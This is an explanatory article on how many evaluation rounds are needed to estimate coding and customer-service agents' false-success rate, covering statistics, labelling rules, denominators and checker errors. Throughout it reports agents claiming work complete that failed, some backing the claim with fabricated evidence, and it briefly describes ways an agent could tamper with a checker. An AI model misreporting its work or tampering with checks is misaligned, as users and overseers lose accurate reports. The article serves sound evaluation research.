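# How many rounds an agent benchmark needs before its false-success rate can be trusted

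## What a false-success rate measures and why one round is not enough

A coding agent is a language model combined with a program called a harness. The harness gives the model its context and its tools, such as a file editor and a command line, and controls when the work ends. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" in the same way.

Evaluators measure an agent by giving it tasks, each with a fixed starting state and a fixed success criterion. A suite is a collection of tasks. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a round is one run of every task in the suite under the same settings, so a suite of 50 tasks yields 50 runs per round. Anthropic calls a run a "trial", and many papers call it an "attempt" or "trajectory". "Harness" can also mean the machinery that sets up the tasks and scores them, as "evaluation harness" does in Jarmak's *Engineering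 Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

An agent usually ends a run by reporting that the task is complete. If an independent check shows that it is not, the run is a false success. The false-success rate is the share of runs that are false successes.

### One run, from instruction to check

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) describe a typical run of BOBA-Bench, a benchmark they built from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a written specification of a change, a copy of the project's code and a submit tool. It reads and edits the code, runs any tests it finds or writes, and then calls the submit tool, which counts as reporting success. A separate program then runs tests on the submitted code that come from the project's own developers and are hidden from the agent.

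The hidden tests are the ground-truth check, and their results depend only on the final state of the code, not on what the agent says about it. The agent's own tests cannot replace them, because an agent that misreads a specification may well write tests that repeat the misreading. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents submit work on the basis of their own tests, and that those tests barely lower the chance of a mistake.

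The same arrangement works outside programming. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Two yes-or-no facts about each run, what the check found and what the agent reported, give four possible outcomes:

| | Agent reports success | Agent says it did not finish |
|---|---|---|
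| **Check passed** | True success | Unclaimed success |
| **Check failed** | **FALSE SUCCESS** | Honest failure |

An unclaimed success wastes someone's time on work that was already right. In an honest failure, the agent doesn't complete the task and says so. Here, "honest" and "false" describe only whether the report matches the result, not the agent's intent.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, classified real runs that belong in the lower row of this table. One of his sources was AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, where some agents finish by writing either "success" or "fail" to a database. Among the 1,879 runs that failed the check and had one of these statuses, 1,425 were false successes and 454 were honest failures. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the proportion is a poor guide to current agents. Advani also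 set aside 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status. Those runs fit neither column, so anyone counting false successes has to decide how to treat them.

### Why a false success costs more than an admitted failure

When an agent crashes, refuses or hands over to a human, somebody can see that work remains, but after a false success nobody has a reason to check. Advani describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has changed the reservation and refunded $686 to a card, though the database has no record of either. The customer leaves satisfied but never receives the refund.

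In software the damage can also spread, because later work builds on the faulty code. BOBA-Bench measures this with chains of 20 requests, where each request starts in a fresh conversation from whatever code the previous one left behind, right or wrong. Cuadron and Gupta found that a request fails about twice as often on a broken codebase as on a clean one. Some of that gap arises because hard requests tend to follow one another. But when agents got the same requests on the developers' own code, they still failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often.

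With no warning, agents repaired between 8% and 30% of newly failing tests by the next request, depending on the model. After a single message that verification had failed, they repaired between 28% and 60%. An agent that admits a failure gives roughly this kind of warning without extra effort. A false success gives no such warning, so a team may reasonably prefer an agent that fails somewhat more often but admits it.

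The false-success rate depends on whether one divides by failed runs or by all runs. Advani counted 616 false successes in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark. That is 36% of the failed runs but 6% of all runs. For the airline and retail tasks alone, his counts give about 10% of all runs.

### A rate from ten runs

Suppose an agent has a true false-success rate of 10% on each of ten tasks. The true rate is an underlying probability, the share of runs that would be false successes over an enormous number of runs. Evaluators can't observe it, so they estimate it from the share in a limited number of runs. Three rounds might go as follows, with figures invented for illustration.

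| Round (constructed) | False successes | Rate in the round | Running total | Running rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 20 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 3 of 30 | 10% |

The agent did not change between rounds. An evaluator who stopped after round 1 would have reported no false successes, which is not unusual, since about one round in three has none at this rate. The final 10% is also uncertain, because one more round with two false successes would raise the running rate to 12.5%.

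Three standard quantities describe how far such estimates scatter. Score each run 1 if it is a false success and 0 if it is not. The *standard deviation* measures how much individual scores spread around their average, and for scores of this kind it equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the rate. At p = 0.10 it is 0.30. The *standard error* measures the spread of the estimate itself, that is, how much the average of n independent runs would vary if somebody repeated the whole exercise:

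$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For ten runs at a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points. A measured rate of 0% or 20% in one round is therefore about one standard error from the true rate, which is ordinary random variation.

An evaluator does not know the true rate, so they use the observed rate in the formula. With 2 false successes in 10 runs, the estimate is 20% and the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), or about 12.6 points. The simplest *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of −5% to 45%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this interval for evaluations with many questions.

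The simple interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that it fails in this way when there is little data. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the large-sample result behind the formula. The problem is worse with 0 false successes in 10 runs, because the estimated standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying that no uncertainty remains. For small samples, the paper recommends alternatives that include the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and does not shrink to a point. For 2 in 10, it runs from about 6% to 51%. For the running total of 3 in 30, it runs from about 3% to 26%, which is still very wide after three rounds.

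The "95%" means that if many evaluators each repeated the experiment and computed an interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. It does not mean that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate, though Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly read it that way.

Using a suite larger than ten tasks reduces the problem but does not remove it. Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models on 280 chains, eight times each, and published both the first-attempt result and the average of all eight. On the first attempt, GLM-5.3 completed 46.4% of chains and GLM-5.3-Flash completed 51.1%, a gap that many readers would take for a real difference. Averaged over eight attempts, the figures were 51.2% and 51.1%. These are completion rates, but a false-success rate is also a share of runs and can vary by chance in the same way.

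Jarmak reports a smaller case from her own evaluation tool. With one run per task, one configuration of an agent led another by 0.054 points on a family of five tasks. Much of the lead came from one task, where the gap was 0.300. When she ran every task three times under each configuration, the lead fell to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the gap on that task disappeared.

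### These tasks, or tasks like these

The constructed example assumed the same 10% rate on every task. In practice the rate varies from task to task, so it matters whether the reader wants to know how often the agent falsely reports success on these exact tasks or how often it would do so on similar tasks, including ones not yet written.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), builds its analysis around this distinction. It calls the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The same distinction applies to false successes.

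As an extreme case, suppose a different agent falsely reports success every time on one task out of ten and never on the other nine. Every round gives its exact rate on these ten tasks, 10%, so further rounds add nothing for somebody who cares only about them. Somebody who cares about similar tasks has a sample of ten tasks, one of them bad, and the standard error of the estimate is about 9.5 points. Even a hundred rounds would not reduce that error, because they add no new tasks. With the earlier agent, whose rate was 10% on every task, ten rounds would cut the standard error from 9.5 points to 3.

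Most agents presumably fall between these extremes. For the general case, Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population. He splits the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) into a part that comes from which questions were drawn and a part that comes from variation between answers to the same question. Repeating the questions shrinks only the second part. In his worked example, where success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100% across questions, six answers per question remove five-ninths of the variance. No number of repeats can remove more than two-thirds, so reducing the variance further requires more questions.

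An estimate for tasks like these in general therefore has a wider interval. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of the publication, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also warns that evaluators often take the standard deviation across questions, divide it by the square root of the number of questions, and use the result for whatever claim they are making. That gives a valid interval for the wider population of questions but one too wide for the fixed benchmark, because it counts stable differences between questions as noise.

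The right question depends on how the rate will be used. A team that reruns a fixed set of known tasks before each release can ask about those tasks alone. A team that wants to leave an agent unattended on new work needs a rate that covers tasks outside the suite. It also needs some reason to think that its work resembles the suite, which an interval can't provide. BOBA-Bench, for instance, contains only Python projects, many of them small, so even a very precise rate from it would be weak evidence about an agent's work on a large system in another language.

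The number of rounds needed also depends on how precise an estimate the decision requires and how rare false successes are. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of runs, halving it takes four times as many runs. Cuadron and Gupta say that the agents they tested report a wrong request as complete "a few times in a hundred". At a rate of 3%, a suite of ten tasks would produce about one false success every three rounds, so an evaluator could run several rounds and still have only one or two to count. That may be enough to show that the rate is below 30%, but it is far too little data to tell 3% from 5%.

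## Deciding what counts as a false success and checking the labels

The interval around a false-success rate narrows as runs accumulate, but the rate itself depends on rules the evaluator chooses: what the ground-truth check requires, what counts as a claim of success, what happens to runs that end without a clear claim, and which runs go into the denominator. These rules are best written down before the first round, because an evaluator who has already seen the results could choose whichever rules give the most convenient number.

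### The success condition

A false success requires a failed check, so a stricter check produces more false successes from the same work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) ran nine models on 69 long programming tasks. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 requests, called steps, and the agent starts each step from the code it left after the previous one. In 18 of the tasks, the agent has to speed up an existing library, and a step passes only if the output is correct and the speedup beats that of a reference solution. Of the failed steps in those tasks, 88.2% had correct output and missed only the speed threshold. If the agent called such a step complete, the step counts as a false success, even though the code works and nearly always runs faster than before.

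That may be the right rule for someone who needs the speed. But a reader who assumes every false success means the software is broken would misread the rate, so the success condition should appear next to it.

The check should also not require anything the agent could not have known. If hidden tests require a function name that isn't in the instructions, an agent can do everything it was asked, report success and still fail. The flaw in the task, not the agent's report, causes this "false success".

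### Recognising a claim of success

A submit tool, as in BOBA-Bench, or a written status, as in AppWorld, makes the claim easy to find, but this only helps if the agent has a real way to report failure. Advani used published AppWorld runs of four agent designs. Two of the designs wrote 2,602 statuses in total, all "success", and he excluded both because a status that never varies gives no information about how the agent assessed its own work. In the two designs he kept, 454 of 2,468 statuses were "fail".

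In tau2-bench the agent talks to a simulated customer, so any claim of success appears in ordinary prose. Advani searched the final message of each failed run for two sets of phrases. One set indicates completion, such as "successfully", "has been", "all set", or a refund followed by a dollar amount. The other indicates failure or a handover, such as "I cannot", "unable to process" or "shall I proceed". He labelled a run a false success if the message had only completion phrases, an honest failure if it had only failure phrases, and ambiguous if it had both or neither. Of the 1,730 failed runs, he labelled 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous.

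This rule takes little compute and gives the same answer every time, but it is crude. It counts the words "has been" as a claim of completion, so "your request has been denied" would count too, unless the message also contained a failure phrase. The rule also gives the same label to an agent that invented a change to a reservation and one that made the change, truthfully said so, and forgot a refund that the task also required.

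Advani checked the rule against human judgement on 200 failed runs, 100 from each of the two main categories. Annotators read the whole run and chose a label before seeing the rule's label. They confirmed 92 of the false successes and 91 of the honest failures. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. In 11 of the 17 disagreements, the annotator thought the run was ambiguous. GPT-5, given the same runs and definitions, matched the human labels 83.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the rule's phrase lists.

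The sample included none of the runs that the rule had called ambiguous. It therefore supports about 567 of the 616, if 92% holds throughout, but it can't be used to estimate how many of the other 361 are false successes.

Zeng and colleagues used a language model for the same job. Claude Opus 5.5 read the agent's last messages from a sample of 2,157 steps, and a step counted as "reported complete" only if the agent claimed completion and named no shortcoming. The model was not shown which agent had written the messages or whether the step had passed. Hiding the outcome is sensible, since a labeller who knows that the work failed may mistake an ordinary sign-off for a claim of completion. A second labelling of 209 steps agreed with the first in 94.5% of comparisons (kappa 0.90). This is good evidence that the labels are repeatable, but it doesn't show that people would have chosen the same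 ones.

### Ambiguous, silent and timed-out runs

Advani's 361 ambiguous runs are more than half as many as his false successes, so how they are counted matters. If none of them is a false success, false successes make up 35.6% of failed runs and 6.2% of all runs. If all of them are, the shares are 56.5% and 9.9%. An evaluator with a few hundred ambiguous runs can read them. Otherwise, it seems better to publish both ends of the range than to choose one without saying so.

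Silent runs can matter even more. In the two AppWorld designs that Advani kept, 1,042 of 3,510 runs ended with no status. His headline figure, that 75.8% of failed runs were false successes, excludes these runs. They stopped partway through the task, so most of them presumably failed too. If all of them did, false successes make up 1,425 of 2,921 failed runs, or 48.8%.

Runs that crash or run out of time also need a rule. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line. It excluded 1,197 of its 5,040 planned runs because they ended abnormally or never completed, mainly through infrastructure or harness problems. That is reasonable for a study of how agents behave, but riskier for a false-success rate, because an agent can also cause an abnormal ending itself, for example by filling the machine's memory. A safer rule is to repeat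 a run only when the logs show a fault that the agent could not have caused, and to decide in advance which faults qualify.

A run that hits the time limit before the agent makes any claim is neither a false success nor an honest failure. It should stay in the total as its own category. Zeng and colleagues found that 19% of their failed steps had no final report, and they similarly kept those steps in the denominator.

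In Multi-step SWE, a step scores zero if its check times out, so a claim of success followed by a timeout counts as a false success. The agent's code may well have caused the delay, but an overloaded machine would produce the same record.

### The denominator

The gap between Advani's two tau2-bench rates, 36% of failed runs and 6% of all runs, appears in every domain. The benchmark checks each run by comparing the database's final state with the state the task required. The runs come from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

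| Domain | All runs | Failed runs | False successes, share of failed runs | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| Total | 9,876 | 1,730 | 35.6% | 6.2% |

The last column is calculated from his counts. Elsewhere he reports ranges of up to 52% for the airline and retail tasks, which do not match his table.

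The 6.2% is the chance that a request given to one of these agents ends in a false success, and the 35.6% is the chance that a failed run comes with a claim of success. Someone who has just read "your refund has been processed" needs a third number, the share of success claims that are false. Advani did not label the messages of runs that passed, so the exact share is unknown. It is at least 7.0%, because that is what the 616 false successes would make up if all 8,146 passing runs had claimed success.

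A false-success rate calculated only over failed runs can rise while an agent improves. Suppose one agent fails 40 of 100 runs and falsely reports success in 10 of those failures, while its successor fails 10 of 100 and falsely reports success in 5. The rate doubles from 25% to 50%, even though users see half as many false successes.

For repeated rounds, the total number of runs is the better main denominator. The evaluator knows it before starting, whereas the number of failures changes from round to round. Dividing by failures alone also leaves fewer runs to estimate from, which raises the number of rounds needed. Publishing the raw counts as well takes little extra work and lets readers work out the other rates.

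The total also depends on the mix of tasks. The 35.6% isn't representative of any of the three domains, and without telecom it would be about 47%. In telecom the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently of the agent, and Advani suggests that this may discourage false claims. He presents this only as a hypothesis, since telecom is his only such domain and it had 15 false successes. Models differ just as widely, with the share of failed runs that were false successes ranging from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

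### Published rates on different denominators

Zeng and colleagues found that agents reported 52% of failed steps as complete. Since 65% of all steps failed, false successes were about 34% of all steps. Agents also reported completion, without caveat, in 73% of the steps that passed. A report of completion was therefore wrong 57% of the time, not much below the 65% failure rate for all steps, so the reports carried little information.

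Models varied widely around that average. When Claude Opus 5.5 reported a step complete, it was wrong 26% of the time, compared with an overall failure rate of 43%. For Grok 4.7 the figures were 82% and 86%, so a step it reported complete was almost as likely to have failed as its steps overall.

These percentages are also shares of steps, and steps in the same chain depend on each other. Steps passed 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% after a failed one. A single early mistake can therefore be counted as several false successes.

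Zhao and colleagues counted a narrower category, fabricated success, in which an agent claims a result or completion and backs it with fake evidence. They found it in 26% of 1,184 failed runs. This excludes cases where an agent simply believes its wrong answer. Their paper's other figure, 15%, covers only the runs where fabrication was the agent's main activity after the failure had become irreversible. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people then reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels.

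Numbers from ordinary use are much lower. In SWE-chat, a public collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, severe overselling appears in 1.8% of conversations. Overselling means that the agent describes its work as more complete or better tested than the transcript supports, and "severe" covers only flagrant or highly consequential cases. A language model assigns the label by reading the transcript, without using hidden tests.

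| Data | What counts | Share of failures | Share of success claims | Share of everything attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (Advani) | Completion phrases and no failure phrases | 35.6% | at least 7.0% | 6.2% of runs |
| AppWorld, two agent designs (Advani) | Status "success" | 75.8%, silent runs excluded | 70.8% | 40.6% of runs |
| Multi-step SWE (Zeng and colleagues) | Reported complete with no shortcoming named | 52% | 57% | about 34% of steps |
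| Command-line tasks (Zhao and colleagues) | Success claimed with fake evidence | 26% | unknown | about 17% of runs |
| SWE-chat | Severe overselling | unknown | unknown | 1.8% of conversations |

Several of these entries were calculated from the published counts. The spread from 1.8% to 75.8% is weak evidence about which agents are more reliable, because the definition, the tasks and the models all change from row to row. For example, the AppWorld runs come from models such as GPT-4 Turbo, and the Multi-step SWE tasks are so hard that most steps fail. To compare an agent with a published figure, a reader needs a row with the same definition and similar tasks, and often there isn't one.

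### Language models as judges of the outcome

When a task has no ground-truth check, evaluators often ask a language model to judge from the run whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with five different prompts on 295 tau2-bench runs. He measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true success. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

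The best result was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached with the agent's closing message removed. It scored about the same, 0.632, when the full task specification, including the expected actions, was added. On AppWorld, the judges saw only the agent's sequence of commands. The best of the three scored 0.537, and Sonnet's score fell to 0.274 when the prompt contained a checklist.

The judges seem to have reacted to confident wording. When Advani asked them to separate false successes from honest failures, they did much worse than chance, scoring between 0.18 and 0.30, because they rated runs in which the agent openly admitted failure as less successful than the false successes. A judge like this would undercount false successes.

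Simple classifiers trained on labelled runs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld for tasks absent from their training data. Advani also reports that when each flagged a tenth of runs, his classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These two percentages are not directly comparable, because his precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. With a share of 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would catch only about 22% of false successes. The gap in AUROC is better evidence because AUROC does not depend on that share.

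The judges were models such as GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer ones may do better. They also could not inspect the database. Until someone shows otherwise, it is safer to use a language model to label what the agent claimed, as Zeng and colleagues did, and to determine the outcome by checking the final state.

### Correct work that the check rejects

Checks of the final state make mistakes too. Suppose an agent does 100 runs. It solves the task and says so in 80, admits failure in 15, and falsely reports success in 5, so its actual false-success rate is 5%. If the checker rejects all the wrong work but also rejects 8 of the 80 correct solutions, the evaluator will count those 8 as false successes too, because the agent claimed success but the check failed. The evaluator will then count 13 false successes and report a rate of 13%.

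More rounds would narrow the interval around the wrong rate. After ten rounds, the evaluator would have about 130 apparent false successes in 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the simple 95% interval would be about 11% to 15%, far above the true rate of 5%.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test, and Rogan and Gladen published a correction for it in 1978. It needs two properties of the checker. Its *sensitivity*, Se, is the share of wrong solutions that it rejects. Its *specificity*, Sp, is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. Among runs in which the agent claimed success, let r be the true share of wrong solutions. The share that the checker rejects is then

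$$r_{obs} = Se \cdot r + (1 - Sp)(1 - r)$$

The first term is the wrong work that the checker catches, and the second is the correct work that it rejects. Solving for r gives

$$r = \frac{r_{obs} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* gives the same derivation for disease prevalence, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the formula to language-model judges.

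In the example, the agent claimed success in 85 runs and the checker rejected 13 of them, so the observed share is 15.3%. Sensitivity is 1, and specificity is 72/80, or 0.90. The formula gives (0.153 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.90, or 5.9% of the 85 claims, which is 5 runs, or 5% of the original 100.

Mixing denominators gives the wrong result. Putting 13% (a share of all runs) into the formula with a specificity of 0.90 (a share of correct solutions) gives 3.3% instead of 5%. Correcting the all-runs rate directly requires the share of all 95 other runs that are not mislabelled, which is 87/95 and gives 5%.

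### What the correction assumes

The evaluator has to know the checker's error rates, and measuring them requires a calibration set, a collection of solutions whose correctness people have established independently. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives how the corrected estimate behaves in large samples, assuming that the calibration set and the test runs are independent samples.

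A small calibration set leaves the corrected false-success rate very uncertain. If the 10% rejection rate in the example came from 80 separate solutions known to be correct, its Wilson interval runs from about 5% to 19%. At the lower end, the corrected false-success rate would be about 9% of all runs. At the upper end, the formula gives a negative number, which evaluators normally replace with zero. The corrected rate could therefore be anywhere from 0% to about 9%, before allowing for chance variation in the 100 runs.

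The checker also has to be reasonably good at telling wrong work from correct work. If it rejects both equally often, the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is zero and the formula is undefined. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the denominator is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. This rules out the correction for most of the judges that Advani tested.

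The assumption most likely to fail for coding agents is that error rates stay constant. A test that is too strict rejects the same correct approach in every round, while the tests for other tasks may always give the right result. The correction can still be right on average if the calibration set covers the same tasks in the same proportions, but it can't identify which of the 13 apparent false successes are real. Applying error rates measured on one agent to another also requires the checker to err equally often on both. An agent whose coding style resembles the reference solutions would probably fail fewer over-strict tests than one that solves problems differently.

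The interval that Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers a workable alternative. It used the correction to estimate how often items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Each of 10,000 repetitions drew 82 papers at random with replacement, drew new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and applied the formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Someone evaluating agents could do the same with whole tasks in place of papers, which would account for the way a checker's mistakes cluster by task.

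### Wrong work that the check accepts

A checker can also be too lenient. If it accepts 2 of the 5 wrong solutions in the example and makes no other mistakes, the evaluator reports 3% instead of 5%. The formula also covers this case, with a sensitivity of 0.6. The two kinds of error can cancel. A checker that accepts 2 wrong solutions and rejects 2 correct ones still gives 5%, although 2 of the 5 runs it labels as false successes are correct.

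This error is harder to notice, because a run that passes the check and claims success looks like a true success. To gauge how common such runs might be, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of the software review 296 AI-written changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in Python projects. The maintainers would have merged only about half of the changes that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR had already adjusted this figure to account for the maintainers accepting only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged.

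Half is too high as an estimate of missed false successes. Some of the rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke other code, but others only had poor style, and an agent that fixes a bug with ugly code and reports it as fixed has reported correctly. The success condition determines whether style counts. The maintainers found the opposite error, where the tests rejected a valid change, for only 1 of 27 issues, but with so few issues the Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 18%.

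A checker may also accept wrong work because the agent's code interferes with it. While building their benchmark, Zeng and colleagues attacked their own checkers. In early versions, a background process could overwrite the score file, and a planted test library could report every test as passing. They then isolated the scoring from the agent's code and reran the attacks against the new checks.

### Testing the check before testing the agent

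OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, are broken. The benchmark has 731 public tasks taken from the history of real projects, and an automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and that review found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share could be higher.

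Most of the faults would inflate a false-success rate. Some tests require implementation details that the instructions never mention, some instructions leave out requirements that the tests check, and others point the agent towards the wrong behaviour. Tests that cover too little of the requested feature would lower the rate, because incomplete work passes. Human reviewers chose insufficient coverage as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

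The problem grows as agents improve. The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they failed 19.7% of tasks, which is less than the estimated share of broken tasks. Broken tasks could therefore account for every remaining failure. They probably don't, but the ratio of false successes to failures would be very hard to interpret on such a benchmark.

A simple test catches part of this problem. Most coding benchmarks come with a reference solution for each task, usually the change that the project's developers made, and a working checker should accept all of them. *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (Centre for Software Excellence, 2026) ran this test on SWE-bench Verified. In the first setup, only 454 of the 500 reference solutions passed. After the team downloaded the official software environments again, 481 passed. An agent that always submitted the reference solution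 and truthfully reported success would have had a measured false-success rate of 9.2% in the first setup and 3.8% in the second. Cuadron and Gupta's estimate for real agents, a few in a hundred, is no larger than these rates.

The team then moved to a clean network and ran all the reference solutions ten times. Of the 500 solutions, 491 passed every round, 2 passed nine of the ten, and 7 never passed. The tasks behind those 7 add the same error to every round, so an evaluator should repair or remove them, however many rounds are planned.

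FeatBench, a benchmark of 156 feature requests, was in much worse condition. In the team's first attempts, an average of 37% of its reference solutions passed. Partial repairs to the software environment raised the pass rate to 83%, and a GPT-5 agent's measured score rose from 21.8% to 41.0%. After further repairs and the removal of one task, 99.8% of the reference solutions passed.

The Centre for Software Excellence also recommends running an "agent" that does nothing, which should fail every task. If it passes one, that task's check accepts unchanged code. Running the reference solution doesn't reveal over-strict checks, because the developers usually wrote the solution and the check together, and running the do-nothing agent reveals only the most lenient checks.

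At a rate of 3%, a round of 500 runs produces about 15 apparent false successes, few enough for someone to read them all and remove the ones where the agent was right. To find wrong work that passed, someone also has to read a random sample of the apparent true successes. That sample has to be larger because most of those runs will be correct.

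## Why identical rounds give different results

The number of false successes will still change from one round to the next after an evaluator has settled the counting rules and repaired the check. The variation comes from the language model, the servers that run it, and the machine where the agent works. It helps to distinguish these causes because extra rounds average out only some of their effects.

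### Token sampling

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the model calculates a probability for every possible choice, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same text.

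A model's text can vary enough between runs to turn a pass into a failure, even when the model uses no tools. In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 100 programming problems five times each, with each answer given in a single message. They used a low but nonzero temperature wherever they could set one. With the longer of two prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 53.8% of its runs but solved only 36% of the problems all five times.

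Evaluators often can no longer lower the temperature. According to *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), current frontier models give users less direct control over sampling than older ones did. In seven identical runs of one task, Claude Opus 4.6 produced between 41 and 626 lines of hand-written CSS, the code that styles a web page, per run. Raising the model's reasoning effort reduced the spread, but it also changes the configuration being tested.

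### Different text at temperature 0

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical text either, because the calculations behind the probabilities vary slightly. Computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, rounding wipes out the 0.1 before the subtraction happens.

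The operations that produce a model's output normally add numbers in a fixed order, and a graphics processor (GPU) that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), written by Horace He, therefore argues against the common explanation that results differ mainly because GPUs do many additions in parallel and combine them in whatever order they finish.

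A server processes requests from many users together in a batch. For speed, its software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches, which changes their order. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, so an evaluator's output depends partly on how many other people are using the model at that moment.

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 began "New York City". When the company switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence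 that the order of addition caused the differences. The fix slows the server down. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Evaluators can apply this fix only to models they run themselves. They would also have to keep the same hardware, because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs can change the output.

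Even then, identical rounds would not make the false-success rate more accurate, because they would repeat a single outcome for each task. A task with a 10% chance of a false success would show a rate of either 0% or 100%, however many rounds the evaluator ran. Users on ordinary busy servers would still get the full range of outcomes. Deterministic inference is more useful for debugging, because it makes a false success easier to replay.

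### Tools, timing and machine resources

An agent also responds to what its tools return. A web search can give new results, a package download can fail, and a slow test can hit a time limit in one round but not the next.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how machine resources affect success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict limit, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

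Part of the change came from fewer crashes. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of runs to fail at the strict limit and 2.1% at three times the recommended resources. The success rate did not measurably change between those two settings, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 percentage points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so agents were solving tasks they could not solve before. On one task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the run crashes before the agent has written any code.

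The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where most tasks need less memory. With ten runs on each of 227 tasks, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic reported only success rates, so its results don't show how a tight limit affects false successes. A tight limit could lower the false-success rate by killing runs before the agent claims success, or raise it by stopping the agent's own tests from running, so that the agent submits unverified work.

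The ground-truth check can also vary. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, tested this without an agent. They took the reference solutions for 740 tasks that require an agent to make software faster, ran each solution three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, and counted how many met their own benchmark's standard in all 12 runs.

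| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference solution valid in all 12 replays |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 411 (83%) |
| GSO | 102 | 39 (38%) |
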